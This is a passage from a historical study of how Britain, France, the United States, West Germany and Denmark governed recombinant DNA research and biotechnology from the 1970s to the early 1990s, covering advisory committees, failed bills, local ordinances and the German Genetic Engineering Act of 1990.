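The assessor multiplies the ratings. For example, if the chance of access were one in a million and the other two chances were one in a thousand each, the overall estimate would be one in a trillion. Using a weakened bacterium lowers the first rating, and using DNA that cannot make a protein lowers the second.

The American tables mostly ranked experiments by the organism the DNA came from. Brenner's method was based on what the gene might do, so a harmless animal gene could need less containment than a gene that causes disease in plants. This was a more logical way to estimate risk, but it depended on somebody having already studied the gene. It also made numbers that could be largely guesswork look precise. According to the York guidance, in many cases the method did not reliably indicate the containment required,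 especially once genetic modifications became more complex.

GMAG hoped that other European countries would prefer the scheme to the NIH rules. However, the CBI wanted Britain to match the United States, EMBO's committee advised against the scheme, and other countries showed little enthusiasm. By March 1979 GMAG was using a version with criteria very close to the American ones.

William Henderson had replaced Wolstenholme as chairman that January. He promised scientists fewer delays and refused to give the union nominees time to consult their members. Some scientists also complained that GMAG, although it included several interest groups, told outsiders very little about its reasoning. At a conference in April, the geneticist Robert Pritchard said it reached decisions "with all the openness of a papal enclave".

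Economic arguments for looser rules were also getting stronger. A House of Commons committee feared that strict controls would drive British researchers abroad. In 1980 government advisers, the research councils and the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, jointly asked for a national biotechnology company and about £10 million for biotechnology research over five years. The Conservative government elected in 1979 favoured both deregulation and the new industry. Hansard (1980) shows that in July 1980 GMAG was already reviewing guidelines that had been in their current form only since January.

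The government abolished GMAG in 1984. In a parliamentary answer (Hansard, *genetic manipulation advisory group*), the education minister Peter Brooke said that experts now believed the hazards were real but smaller than people had feared, and that growing industrial use required a different arrangement. The Health and Safety Commission took over with a new Advisory Committee on Genetic Manipulation (ACGM). Employers and employees had seats on ACGM alongside scientific and medical experts, but public-interest groups did not. ACGM's first chairman was Robert Williams, whose working party had proposed GMAG eight years earlier.

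Britain therefore moved oversight from a research body to a workplace safety body without passing a dedicated statute, which existing safety law made less necessary. Industrial growth helped cause this move, as the condition about industry stakes predicts.

### France keeps control in its research agency

In 1975, the French government set up an ethical review group and a separate control commission through its state research agency, the Délégation générale à la recherche scientifique et technique (DGRST). The French biochemist Kaplan (2012) says in a history, *Ingeniería genética*, that the commission applied the NIH rules until France wrote its own in 1977. Researchers had to tell the commission about an experiment before they began it.

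The French arrangement was closer to the American one than GMAG was, because in both a research agency supervised the research it was promoting. The French also copied the American text at first and then made it less strict, which allowed the adenovirus experiment at the Pasteur Institute to go ahead.

According to Kaplan, most of the opposition in France came from inside the laboratories. Environmentalists, far-left activists and some unions campaigned at the Pasteur Institute and at a molecular biology institute at Jussieu, in Paris. In 1980 some of them published a collective account of their campaign under the name Agata Mendel. The campaign delayed the preparation of special laboratories and the start of some research programmes. Kaplan considers the original fears groundless and is not a neutral witness, but this makes his admission that the campaign caused delays more credible.

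The French state also wanted a biotechnology industry. It supported several industrial projects and helped set up a specialised company, Groupe Génie Génétique. A report for President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing predicted that biotechnology would create 30,000 jobs in ten years. Teichmann cites official comments that the field might receive the same special treatment as nuclear power, space and computing, and concludes that strict controls were unlikely. No statute was expected when he wrote in 1983.

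France is therefore a difficult case for the condition about industry stakes, which predicts a statute as commercial work grows. The French government's commercial hopes gave it a reason to avoid one. But the stakes of established companies might have a different effect from a state's plans for companies that barely exist, and in the early 1980s most of France's commercial work was still at the planning stage.

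The French research ministry kept an important role for years. While binding rules were in preparation, the government told the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, that a national commission under the ministry would write the guide for classifying microorganisms by risk. The binding rules came after the European directives of 1990.

Other countries combined the same elements differently. In the Netherlands, the Royal Academy of Arts and Sciences ran a committee that initially had no public members. It started with rules modelled on those of NIH and required researchers to register every experiment. The committee also favoured legislation alongside the guidelines, which shows that scientists did not always oppose statutes. Canada's Medical Research Council based its December 1978 revision on the new NIH rules, but treated viruses separately and preferred biological to physical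 containment. Existing law allowed Canadian health officials to inspect laboratories.

### Did union seats create acceptance?

Kaplan's comparison supports the idea that Britain won acceptance by including the unions. He writes that British protest was calmer than American protest and ended early, when unions and other representatives joined GMAG. In France, some unions were fighting the research from inside the laboratories. The timing also fits, since Hoyle demanded union seats in 1975, GMAG provided them, and the later disputes were mostly about secrecy and delay rather than whether the research should happen.

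But there was little public opposition in Britain to begin with. Huzair cites earlier research that found even less public concern there than in the United States. Ministers had also accepted the research before any trade unionist joined GMAG, since the Ashby working party had recommended going ahead in January 1975. Huzair argues that government, employers and unions already trusted each other and were used to making safety policy together. On this view, GMAG's membership was more a result of acceptance than a cause of it.

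This was trust between organisations rather than trust in biologists. If the unions had been content to let scientists judge the danger, they would have had less reason to want seats. They soon had another reason for caution, when a smallpox outbreak at the University of Birmingham in August 1978 killed a medical photographer who worked there. The government's expert group on dangerous germs had approved the laboratory's work, and an inquiry found that the laboratory had broken the group's voluntary standards in many ways. GMAG still relaxed its own rules within months, which is hard to explain by growing public confidence in laboratory scientists.

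In *Molecular Politics*, Wright (1994) draws on archives and interviews in Britain and the United States to explain policy mainly by the relative power of scientists, companies, unions and governments. In this account, the unions were strong enough to keep British policy different from American policy between 1976 and 1978, but pressure for deregulation and fear of foreign competition then overcame their objections. If Wright is right, the later calm does not prove that the unions were satisfied, because they may have lost.

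*The Politics of Uncertainty* (1986), by David Bennett, Peter Glasner and David Travis, focuses on how British scientists dealt with society and the political establishment while research moved faster than regulation. Reviewing the book in *Manipulating Genetic Research*, Kingsbury calls it detailed and factual but complains that it misses the essence of Britain's "unique experiment in the process of regulating scientific research". The book's emphasis on uncertainty suggests a reason for including unions that does not depend on distrust. When nobody can measure a danger, expertise alone cannot settle how much of it laboratory workers should accept.

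If union and public seats were necessary for acceptance, weakening them after 1978 should have revived the opposition. Henderson stopped waiting for the unions in 1979 and the public-interest members lost their seats in 1984, but neither Huzair nor Taylor describes a revolt. This is only weak evidence that the seats were unnecessary, because the hazards seemed smaller by then and the unions still had seats on ACGM.

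The seats probably helped secure the unions' cooperation in the first two years, but ministers and most of the public had already accepted the research. France kept a research agency in charge despite open distrust among some laboratory staff, which suggests that officials' confidence mattered more than that of everyone affected. That conclusion is uncertain, though, because the French government was trying to build a biotechnology industry and so had a reason to leave the scientists in charge whether or not it trusted them.

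## Failed laws in the United States and West Germany, 1976 to 1981

Britain and France controlled recombinant DNA research without a dedicated statute. Politicians in the United States and West Germany tried to pass one and failed. Scientists in both countries campaigned against the bills, although many American scientists had first asked Congress for a law because of events in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

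### The Cambridge hearings

In early 1976 Harvard planned to build a P3 laboratory for recombinant DNA work, with $500,000 from NIH. It advertised a public meeting about the "renovation" in the classified section of a local newspaper, without mentioning recombinant DNA, and few people came. Some Harvard biologists objected, including Ruth Hubbard and her husband, the Nobel laureate George Wald. In June the *Boston Phoenix* ran a cover story about the dispute, and the story reached the mayor of Cambridge, Alfred Vellucci.

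Vellucci enjoyed confronting Harvard and had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard for parking. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, argues that Vellucci's hearings made research policy a question of urban public health. NIH's rules covered what happened inside a laboratory, but Vellucci also asked about the sewers and whether such work belonged in one of the most densely populated cities in the country. Science for the People, the group that had sent an open letter to Asilomar, warned that the laboratory's exhaust would blow towards a daycare centre. Treating the laboratory as a health hazard also gave the city legal authority, because Massachusetts towns could ban activities that might injure public health, regardless of who funded them.

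The first hearing took place on 23 June 1976, the day NIH released its guidelines. After a second hearing on 7 July, the council declared a moratorium on the research and appointed a review board of residents. Scheffler puts the moratorium at three months, while Leber (2025), in *Eine Kontroverse auf Tape*, puts it at six. Leber counts nine people on the board. They included physicians, clerical workers, a former mayor and the sociologist Sheldon Krimsky, and spent five months cross-examining experts.

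In January 1977 the board recommended letting the research go ahead under conditions, which the council put into an ordinance. The ordinance banned P4 work, required all other work to follow the NIH Guidelines strictly, and created a city committee to oversee the universities' own biohazard committees. Time's *Doomsday* described the standards as only slightly stricter than NIH's. The lay board had therefore accepted most of the scientists' technical judgments. The larger change was that the ordinance also applied to companies with no federal grant. David Baltimore, by then a Nobel laureate at MIT, complained that some experiments were "legal by NIH" standards but forbidden in Cambridge.

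Leber argues that historians have made the Cambridge episode into a myth of public participation. Many of them relied on an interview collection, built by the historian Charles Weiner at MIT, that gave Cambridge a central place, and Krimsky wrote one of the standard histories after sitting on the board. Harvard never used the finished laboratory for P3 experiments, because NIH had relaxed its rules by then. These are good reasons not to treat Cambridge as typical. But Leber also thinks the controversy had its greatest effect in Washington, where Senator Edward Kennedy of Massachusetts took up the issue.

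### How American scientists came to oppose a law

San Diego, Princeton, Berkeley and other university towns had their own disputes, and several passed local rules. Researchers feared facing different requirements in every town. *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill*, a news report by Fields from August 1977, says that many of them had urged Congress that spring to set uniform rules for universities and industry.

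Teichmann counts sixteen bills before Congress in 1977, although a note in the same article gives fifteen for the whole period from 1977 to 1981. Kennedy's bill, S. 1217, worried scientists most. It would have created an independent national commission to set safety standards and license every laboratory doing the work. It would also have provided for about 50 federal inspectors and fines for violations. Six of the eleven commissioners would have been non-biologists. On each local biohazard committee, a third of the members would have been non-biologists with no connection to the institution.

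According to the Senate report on the bill, oversight was not left to the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare because the department included NIH, which paid for much of the research. This was an objection to the central feature of the 1976 arrangement, under which NIH both promoted the research and oversaw it.

Harlyn Halvorson, a Brandeis University biologist and the previous president of the American Society for Microbiology, led much of the opposition. He said the bill would create an expensive bureaucracy and give too much authority to laypeople. More than two dozen scientific groups agreed on principles for an acceptable law. They wanted the department to keep control and be free to change the standards, and they wanted local committees to have substantial powers and include many researchers. Halvorson said a House bill met most of these conditions. The societies were therefore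 willing to accept a statute in 1977 if it left scientists with most of the control.

The evidence was also changing. Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, an article sympathetic to the scientists, reports that by April 1977 Berg, Cohen and the microbiologist Roy Curtiss had concluded that their original fears were greatly overstated. In June, 137 delegates to a Gordon Conference signed a letter to Congress opposing Kennedy's bill. The alarm had started in 1973 at an earlier meeting in this series of scientific conferences. Halvorson argued that in four years of experiments, inserting foreign DNA had either left the host bacteria no more dangerous or made them less so.

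Teichmann names three groups that lobbied against legislation: drug manufacturers, scientists who feared losing the American lead, and patent lawyers. Teichmann says the lawyers wanted to exploit a Supreme Court decision allowing patents on living organisms, but the court made that decision in 1980, well after the main bills had stalled. People with an interest in patents were already following the bills in 1977, however. That August, the University of Minnesota's patent administrator thanked a federal patent lawyer for news of them. Fornell (1977) wrote in *Letter from G. Willard Fornell to Norman J. Letker* that it was hard to know which bill most deserved the university's efforts, but that the department seemed a better overseer than Kennedy's alternative.

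Lobbying alone was probably not enough to defeat every bill. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* attributes the bills' failure to divisions in Congress. Some members wanted strong controls and penalties, some trusted scientists to regulate themselves, and some preferred to leave the matter to local governments. This last group had reason to dislike the clause universities most wanted, which would have allowed federal standards to override local ones. Harvard lobbied for such a clause, according to the Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA*. A House committee approved a bill containing one in March 1978, according to Chira's *House Committee Passes Recombinant DNA Bill*, but Congress never enacted it.

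Some legislators also thought existing laws on toxic substances, workplace safety and public health would be enough for now. Teichmann disagreed, because most of those laws required officials to know something about a hazard before they could act, and nobody knew much about this one. By the end of 1978, however, NIH had relaxed its guidelines, and a new law seemed less urgent.

The NIH Guidelines remained in use after all the bills failed. NIH was still amending them in 2024, and they now cover synthetic as well as recombinant nucleic acids. They bind more people than just scientists with NIH grants. Under the 1980 version, an institution that took NIH money for recombinant DNA research had to follow the rules in all such research, including projects funded by others. The guidelines still do not bind companies without NIH money, although local law may require those companies to follow them.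 Scheffler counts ninety communities in greater Boston with their own rules by 2024, and Cambridge and other cities there wrote the NIH Guidelines into theirs.

### Why Boston's companies wanted binding rules

Companies could escape local rules by moving, and some in California chose their locations with this in mind. Genentech's general counsel recalled that the company settled in industrial South San Francisco partly because of protests in Berkeley. Biogen, which an international group of scientists founded in 1978, also began by avoiding regulation. Walter Gilbert, a co-founder, feared that the Cambridge ordinance would delay his research at Harvard, so he went to Porton Down in Britain to do important cloning experiments.

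In 1980 Biogen started looking for an American laboratory. One investor warned it about Cambridge's biohazards committee, but the company's American scientific advisers insisted on being close to Harvard and MIT. Biogen also considered neighbouring cities, but it found no suitable site in Somerville, and officials in Malden were worried about the work. Biogen's vice president for finance concluded that Cambridge was preferable because it had already been through its dispute over the work, whereas there was "uncertainty in surrounding communities".

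Biogen's enquiries then revealed that the council had accidentally repealed its recombinant DNA rules in 1978. The city's oversight committee had also lost so many members that it could barely function. Biogen worked with the city to restore the rules and extend them to manufacturing, which would use far more bacteria than research did. The company promised to sterilise its waste before releasing it into the sewers and accepted inspections, health monitoring and fees. But it refused to apply for a new permit every year, because the city could then have closed a plant on which Biogen had spent millions of dollars. The council settled for annual inspections and passed the revised ordinance in April 1981 by eight votes to one, with Vellucci against.

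The Genetics Institute, another company founded by a Harvard scientist, chose a building in Somerville, which had no ordinance. About 200 residents came to discuss the plan in early 1981. The aldermen were unwilling to issue a permit and seemed ready to consider a complete ban, so the company gave up the site. It then went to Boston and met opposition in Mission Hill, a neighbourhood that had already spent years fighting a diesel power plant. Boston wrote an ordinance much like Cambridge's and the company opened there, but it had no room for manufacturing and moved to Cambridge in 1982.

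Binding rules also helped companies borrow. A laboratory could cost four times as much as ordinary office space and was hard to convert to another use, so lenders worried that local opposition might delay or stop a project. Banks and landlords asked the Cambridge committee for proof that a company had city approval. In the early 1990s the Massachusetts Biotechnology Council, an industry group, offered other towns a model ordinance similar to Cambridge's.

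Scheffler's evidence is convincing because it includes what Biogen's managers told one another privately as well as what they told the city. It does not show that the ordinance alone attracted the industry, since Harvard and MIT were a strong reason to come anyway. Companies wanted rules that would not change after they had built a laboratory, but in a 1990 survey, two-thirds of them were concerned that local rules would be an obstacle.

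### West Germany's guidelines and the ZKBS

West German scientists spent 1976 and 1977 deciding between the American and British rules. The German Research Foundation (DFG), which funds university research, was inclined to let its grant holders choose. A committee of the Max Planck Society, which runs many of the country's leading research institutes, preferred the American rules. Von Schwerin, Klassen and Brandt (2023) note in *Gentechnik und die Max-Planck-Gesellschaft*, a history based largely on the society's archives, that the American rules were easier on researchers.

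In February 1978 the federal cabinet approved voluntary guidelines that combined the two. They graded experiments by risk, prescribed physical and biological containment, and required each project to have a leader and a safety officer. They also put unusual emphasis on the health of laboratory workers, who had to have regular check-ups and blood tests. Laboratories were to keep each worker's blood serum for at least two years after the worker left.

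The government also created the Central Commission for Biological Safety, or ZKBS, to review proposals. Teichmann describes its twelve members as three groups of four:

- experts working with recombinant DNA;
- experts in other fields who knew about safety in biological research, for example in microbiology or hygiene;
- prominent people from bodies such as trade unions, industry and research funders.

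Teichmann compares this to the broad membership of GMAG in Britain. Von Schwerin and colleagues consider it closer to American-style scientific peer review, and their view is supported by the fact that scientists filled eight of the twelve seats. The other four went to one person from the DFG, one from the unions and two from industry. Unions therefore had much less weight than in GMAG, while companies were represented from the start.

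### The minister's bill

In July 1978, five months after the guidelines, the research ministry sent out a draft law on gene technology. The new minister, Volker Hauff, equated the risks with those of nuclear power, and his first draft included prison sentences of up to five years for some violations. The draft surprised the Max Planck Society, which was preparing to make the February guidelines binding on its institutes.

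The idea of legislating came from inside the West German government, and no mass campaign backed the bill. The American bills, by contrast, followed noisy local disputes. Von Schwerin and colleagues describe the German debate before the end of the 1970s as mainly a discussion among scientists and officials, who talked about the public more than with it. Friedrich Cramer, a Max Planck director, said in 1977 that the German public was much less ready than the American one to discuss such questions responsibly.

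Politicians did share some wider anxieties, however. Brandt (2025), in *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, traces German criticism of the "new biology" to the 1960s, when philosophers, sociologists and some biologists linked Nazi eugenics to American talk of cloning and improving humans. The first baby conceived by in-vitro fertilisation was born in Britain in the month Hauff's draft appeared. Peter Hans Hofschneider, a Max Planck virologist who had attended Asilomar, later complained that people wanted a law because they disapproved of test-tube babies, but were getting one that dealt only with bacteria.

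Hofschneider and other scientists told a parliamentary committee in October 1978 that ordinary recombinant DNA research was safer than routine work in a diagnostic laboratory, where staff handle germs they have not yet identified. A DFG observer noted that the committee members accepted the scientists' arguments but still felt uneasy, and that the subject reminded them of the thalidomide disaster, among other things. Hofschneider had compared the laboratory strain of *E. coli* to a domestic pig and its natural relatives to wild boar. Some of these simple explanations gave the impression that the scientists were playing down the danger.

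The ministry revised the draft in February 1979 after hearing from scientific organisations and industry. In March Hauff defended it before the Max Planck Society's senate. The society replied in May that it respected the political wish for a binding rule but considered any gene technology law premature and an interference with freedom of research. The DFG had already advised the ministry to suspend work on the bill, and the ZKBS opposed it too. In September the ministry invited more than 40 German and foreign biologists to a three-day hearing, after which foreign scientists also advised against a law.

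The ministry shelved the bill in 1980, the year Andreas von Bülow replaced Hauff, and in July 1981 it announced that it saw no need for legislation. Von Schwerin and colleagues attribute much of this to pressure from the scientific organisations. Their history is based on the Max Planck Society's own files and may overstate the society's influence, but the DFG and the ZKBS also pressed against legislation. West Germany did not pass a gene technology law until 1990.

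### Evidence, freedom and foreign competition

Scientists in both countries argued that experience had shown the danger to be small. This argument had a weakness in West Germany. Hans-Georg Schweiger, who chaired the Max Planck Society's safety committee, told the society's senate that the dangers were purely hypothetical, but the official reply he had prepared for the society to send to the ministry said that nobody could yet assess the risks precisely enough to write a law. This uncertainty was a good reason to keep detailed rules out of a statute, but it could equally have been a reason for caution.

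Scientists in both countries also defended their freedom to do research, though on different grounds. The German constitution protects freedom of research, so the Max Planck Society could present the bill as a threat to a basic right. American scientists relied more on professional tradition. Fredrickson later described belief in scientists' autonomy and right to regulate themselves as the central theme of the controversy. When Halvorson objected to Kennedy's bill, this became a practical dispute about how many committee seats should go to laypeople.

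Foreign competition was a stronger argument against legislation in West Germany than in the United States, because Congress had already failed to pass a law. American scientists had warned that a law would make the United States lose its lead. The Max Planck Society could warn that West Germany would be the first country with a gene technology law, which might put its researchers at a disadvantage. German biologists also pointed out that the United States and Britain were relaxing their rules.

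Thomas Trautner, a Max Planck geneticist on the ZKBS, told the society's president that a law would mark the field as dangerous indefinitely. An agency could loosen guidelines quickly, as NIH had just done, whereas a parliament would have to amend or repeal a statute. This was a reasonable argument for guidelines if the risks really were falling. But relying on guidelines would have been a disadvantage if later experiments had found a serious hazard and researchers had been slow to tighten their own rules.

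### What companies stood to gain

Companies' growing interest in genetic engineering seems to have made a federal law less likely in the United States. The NIH Guidelines did not bind companies and a statute would have, so drug manufacturers had a good reason to defend the guidelines. Teichmann thought in 1983 that the prospects for national regulation were getting worse as genetic engineering firms grew and their share prices rose. If scientist-led governance needs an absence of industry stakes, this growing interest should have made a law more likely. The simple version of that condition therefore fails in the American case, although the scientists' opposition and the divisions in Congress might have stopped the bills without industry's help.

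German companies are harder to blame for the failure of Hauff's bill. Von Schwerin and colleagues attribute its defeat mainly to scientists, and in 1981 members of the Max Planck Society's senate were still saying that someone needed to tell German industry about possible applications. But some of the experts already had commercial interests. Hofschneider helped found Biogen in 1978, the year he joined the ZKBS and testified to parliament. He had defended scientific self-control before then, so the company does not explain his opinions, but it did mean he could profit from a technique whose risks he was judging for the government.

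Rudolf Bernhardt, the society's legal expert, doubted that a law was necessary yet, but he warned his colleagues not to look as if they opposed a bill merely because it might make their work harder. He also said that guidelines would be inadequate unless everyone who might create a danger, especially industry, agreed to follow them.

Companies' attitudes to regulation depended on what could stop their work. Nationally, American firms were already free to use recombinant DNA, so a federal law could only add restrictions. In Somerville, the Genetics Institute could not open its laboratory even though there was no ordinance for it to follow.

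## Statutes replace guidelines in Denmark, West Germany and the European Community, 1984 to 1993

In the 1980s European companies began moving recombinant DNA from laboratories into factories and met local objections like those that had stopped the Genetics Institute in Somerville. Researchers also wanted to test modified organisms in fields.

Guidelines written for laboratories suited neither factories nor field trials. A factory grows bacteria in large tanks, discharges waste water and needs an industrial permit, which involves neighbours and local officials. The 1976 rules suited field trials even less, because they relied on containing organisms that a field trial deliberately releases.

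An incident in West Germany in 1987 exposed one of the gaps in the guidelines. *Splicing genes, splitting society* (Gill, 1995) recounts that Walter Klingmüller, a scientist at Bayreuth, asked the Federal Health Office to approve the release of modified *Rhizobium*, a soil bacterium. The office replied that it had no authority, because the guidelines covered only DNA joined in a test tube and Klingmüller had let living bacteria exchange it. He released the bacteria without approval, and the German public saw this as close to illegal, although the guidelines did not forbid it.

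### Denmark bans releases, with exceptions

Denmark was already considering a law in 1980, when EMBO's committee advised against one. Public debate grew over the next few years, as the country's two insulin producers, Novo and Nordisk Gentofte, prepared to manufacture with genetically modified organisms. The centre-right government had no majority, and other parties often outvoted it on environmental questions.

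On 4 June 1986 the Danish parliament passed the Environment and Genetic Engineering Act. The Scientist's *Danes Ban Genetic Release* described it as the only set of rules of its kind that a parliament had enacted. The Act banned the release of genetically engineered organisms, but the environment minister could allow it "in special cases". Factories also needed the minister's approval to dispose of waste water containing such organisms, and biotechnology companies had to meet the same criteria as heavily polluting industries. The Act did not regulate research and development.

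Ministers then gave parliament a part in individual decisions too. *GMO regulation in Denmark* (Pagh, 2006) explains that they notify the parliamentary environment committee of each draft decision before deciding on a release. The Act does not require this, but they have done it in every case since 1986. A Danish researcher who wanted to plant a modified beet needed the consent of a minister who reported to parliament, whereas an American researcher in 1976 had to satisfy other scientists and a funding agency.

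The ban did not stop field trials. By 2003 Danish authorities had decided 40 applications for experimental releases and had permitted trials of modified potatoes, maize, rape, sugar beet and fodder turnips. An Act of 6 June 1991, passed to carry out two European directives, replaced the near-ban with a more ordinary permit system. Pagh also notes that the 1986 Act was meant to prevent "harmful" effects and the 1991 Act "undesirable" ones, which gave officials more discretion. This could help applicants, but it could also let a minister refuse a release that nobody had shown to be harmful.

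Jesper Toft of NOAH, Denmark's most influential environmental group, welcomed the 1986 law but said its effectiveness remained to be seen. Because the law restricted the technology's use in factories and fields but not in research, it looks more like a response to environmental campaigners than a favour to companies, though companies did gain a definite procedure for getting production approved.

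### The West German inquiry of 1984 to 1987

The West German government had dropped its own gene technology bill in 1981 and kept the 1978 guidelines. The research ministry revised these several times, mainly to widen their scope. According to von Schwerin and colleagues, from May 1986 the guidelines bound everyone who received federal research money, but the minister could only urge companies to follow them.

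Gloede, Bechmann and colleagues (1993), in *Biologische Sicherheit bei der Nutzung der Gentechnik*, a study for the German parliament, date the wider public debate in West Germany to 1984 and say it was mostly about reproductive medicine and human genetics. The Green Party, which had entered parliament in 1983, opposed genetic engineering outright. Gill describes a broad coalition that included parts of the trade unions and the Catholic and Protestant churches, and divided even the two largest parties. Opponents often compared genetic engineering to nuclear power.

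In 1984 the Bundestag, West Germany's lower house of parliament, set up an inquiry into the opportunities and risks of gene technology. In January 1987 the inquiry published a report with almost 200 recommendations. One of the most important called for parliament to make safety rules legally binding on both research laboratories and production plants. The inquiry also recommended putting more experts in labour, health and environmental protection on the ZKBS, the expert commission that reviewed proposals under the guidelines. Williams's *In West Germany, Biotechnology Faces Its Day Of Reckoning* reported that the inquiry recommended a total ban on releasing modified microorganisms.

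The inquiry also raised a scientific question that the experiments of the 1970s had not settled. Many molecular biologists used what Gloede and colleagues call an "additive" model, in which the risk of a modified organism is the sum of the risks of its parts. Under this model, inserting a harmless gene into a harmless host should produce a harmless organism. Supporters of a "synergistic" model replied that a gene's effect depends on the genes around it, so a new combination might behave in ways that nobody could predict from its parts.

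The two camps disagreed more about releasing organisms in the field than about laboratory work. Even supporters of the synergistic model seldom thought that contained work with *E. coli* K-12 was uncontrollable, but both sides warned against assuming that other organisms would be equally safe. Scientists' reassuring evidence about K-12 therefore covered only part of what politicians had to decide in the 1980s. This makes West Germany a weaker example of a country that legislated despite having the same evidence as other countries.

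The government had started work on a law before the inquiry finished. In May 1986 the cabinet asked the health ministry to examine how to quickly introduce compulsory licences for genetic laboratories. This took the lead away from the research ministry, which paid for much of the work and no longer wanted a law.

### Permits for the Hoechst insulin plant

Hoechst, a chemical and drug company in Frankfurt, had hoped to make insulin with modified bacteria at full scale by the mid-1980s. Williams, in *Biotech Plant Draws Fire In Germany*, describes a $40 million project in three stages. The first would grow the bacteria, the second extract proinsulin (from which insulin can be made), and the third produce the insulin. Hoechst needed permits from the state of Hesse under the Federal Immission Control Act, a general law on pollution from industrial plants.

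The ZKBS considered LP1, the lowest safety level for large-scale production, sufficient, but the state permit office required the stricter LP2. According to *Beherrschbarkeit der Umwelt- und Gesundheitsgefahren gentechnischer Produktionsanlagen, Laboratorien und gentechnisch hergestellter Produkte* (Hensel, Garbe and Rust, 1990), the ZKBS feared that other permit offices would copy this requirement and told Hesse to rely more on the ZKBS's expertise in future. Hensel, Garbe and Rust were Green members of parliament and thought the ZKBS wanted to keep standards low. Their account still shows that scientists' advice did not bind officials issuing an industrial permit.

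Hoechst received its permit for the second stage, but the state office suspended it after several hundred citizens objected. An environmental group had submitted a 20-page document that officials wanted to study with help from the federal health authority. Hoechst's chairman, Wolfgang Hilger, called the setback "terrifying" and "ridiculous".

From September 1988, amended regulations under the same pollution law gave the public a right to take part in licensing all such plants. Hensel and colleagues report that Behring, BASF and Grünenthal then applied for permits, and that in all three cases objectors persuaded officials that the applications contained too little information to judge the danger. The officials halted the procedures and asked for more information. At a four-day hearing on the Behring plant in Marburg in September 1989, the water authorities admitted that they had neither the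 staff nor the equipment to check waste water for recombinant DNA.

Citizens meanwhile challenged Hesse's approval of the Hoechst plant in court. On 6 November 1989 the Hesse administrative court in Kassel ordered the company to stop construction. The judges wrote that nobody could build or operate such plants "as long as the Parliament does not specifically allow the use of gene technology", in the translation from the Los Angeles Times' *W. German Gene Plant Blocked*.

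### Why the court wanted an act of parliament

The ruling combined two ideas from German constitutional law. The first is that basic rights can require the state to act, as well as limit what it may do. A company can use its freedom of occupation to resist state interference, and a scientist can use freedom of research. But the right to life and health obliges the state to protect people from dangers that others create.

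The second idea is the *Gesetzesvorbehalt*, or reservation to statute, under which some decisions are valid only if parliament has made them by passing a law. German courts apply it to decisions with serious consequences for basic rights. In 1978, for example, the Federal Constitutional Court held that parliament had to decide whether to permit nuclear power. Parliament had already done so by enacting an atomic energy law, so the requirement was met.

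Gloede and colleagues explain how the Hesse judges applied these ideas to the insulin plant. The judges put the state's duty to protect life and health above the freedom to do business or research. Because genetic engineering might endanger the people whom the state had to protect, parliament had to decide whether to allow it. No existing law contained a decision to allow it, including the Federal Immission Control Act, which covered industrial plants in general. Hesse's officials therefore had no legal basis for a permit, however carefully they had examined the plant.

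Guidelines could not meet this objection because a ministry had issued them, and a ministry cannot make a decision that the constitution reserves to parliament. The judges were asking who had the authority to accept the risk, so it did not matter whether the ZKBS was right that LP1 was safe enough. Scientists had used the constitution's protection of research to fight the bill of 1978. Eleven years later, their opponents could use the same constitution to argue that no arrangement, at least for production plants, was lawful without a statute.

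Many lawyers criticised the ruling for reversing a normal assumption of liberal law, that people may usually do whatever the law does not forbid and the government has to justify a ban. Under the Hesse ruling, a company could not use the technology until parliament had permitted it. The legal scholars Wolfgang Graf Vitzthum and Tatjana Geddert-Steinacher objected that the state must justify prohibiting a freedom, and that people need no justification to exercise it. Gerd Winter and his colleagues defended the ruling because it treated accepting a new technology as a decision for society as a whole.

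The ruling's critics largely prevailed. Gloede and colleagues found that later courts and legal scholars took a less strict view, partly because the original judges had not distinguished between technologies with very different risks. The ruling therefore shows that a constitution can rule out governance by guidelines if judges read it strictly, but other German judges might have let Hoechst build its plant.

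### The Genetic Engineering Act of 1990

The ruling sped up a law that the government was already preparing. In January 1989 the government had sent parliament its *Bericht des Bundesministers für Jugend, Familie, Frauen und Gesundheit über gesetzliche Regelungen* (1989), which had a section on the need for a statute. The cabinet approved a bill on 12 July, four months before the judges ruled. Gill says the government drew up its proposal when the court decided, which gives the ruling too much credit for starting the process. The ruling did make delay more damaging, however. Gloede and colleagues remark that parliament has seldom passed such a large and disputed law so quickly, and they list the ruling among the reasons.

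Company representatives wanted the bill to bring a quick legal settlement and were prepared to accept more paperwork in return. An observer from the Max Planck Society commented that for industry this only meant paying for more lawyers. Scientists found the paperwork unacceptable, and the research ministry rejected an early draft outright on their behalf. But both groups refused when the government suggested that the ZKBS should also consider ethical and social questions.

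Scientific organisations were less effective than they had been in 1979. The Max Planck Society and the DFG failed to agree on a joint position for the parliamentary hearing in January 1990. Ernst-Ludwig Winnacker, a geneticist and the DFG's vice-president, suggested a public declaration in favour of gene technology, but Max Planck directors feared it would only help their opponents. Forty-two staff representatives at Max Planck institutes also criticised his text because it described the economic benefits of the research and left out the social harm it might cause.

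The Bundestag passed the bill in March 1990 and the Bundesrat, which represents the state governments, approved it in May. It came into force on 1 July. The Act prohibited genetic engineering unless the operator had registered the work or obtained a permit, and it applied to companies as well as to universities. Its main provisions were:

- **Laboratory research.** Work at the lowest of four safety levels needed only registration. At the other three levels a laboratory needed a permit for the facility, but the public had no right to a hearing.
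- **Field trials.** The applicant needed federal approval after a public hearing. Officials had to grant it within three months if the applicant met the conditions, which included using the latest safety measures and causing no harm that the purpose of the release could not justify.
- **Liability.** An operator had to pay for damage even if it had followed every rule and nobody could have foreseen the danger, up to a limit of 160 million marks.

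The research ministry and the scientific organisations had fought for the easier procedures for research, which became known as the "research privilege". The Act's two official purposes were to protect people and the environment and to promote genetic engineering. Environmental groups wanted to remove the second, pointing out that nobody had thought of promoting the car industry in a traffic law. Gloede and colleagues report that lawyers soon agreed that protection came first.

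Much of the scientists' technical work survived. In March 1990 the government told the Deutscher Bundestag that the bill built on the "proven" rules of the existing guidelines. But the states now decided on permits for laboratories and factories, and a federal health agency decided on releases. The ZKBS advised both. Companies had supported state permitting because they wanted to get all their permits from the same authorities, but the research ministry had wanted a central system.

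The ZKBS changed less than its legal position did. By 1995 it had 15 members instead of 12, and one of the new seats went to environmental associations. Ten of the 15 were scientists, the same two-thirds share as before. Although scientists no longer made the decisions, Gill found that the committee still had a substantial influence on how officials classified experiments. Its chairman, Gerd Hobom, publicly described it as a counterweight to public suspicion and blamed the media for irrational over-regulation.

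### What the European directives required

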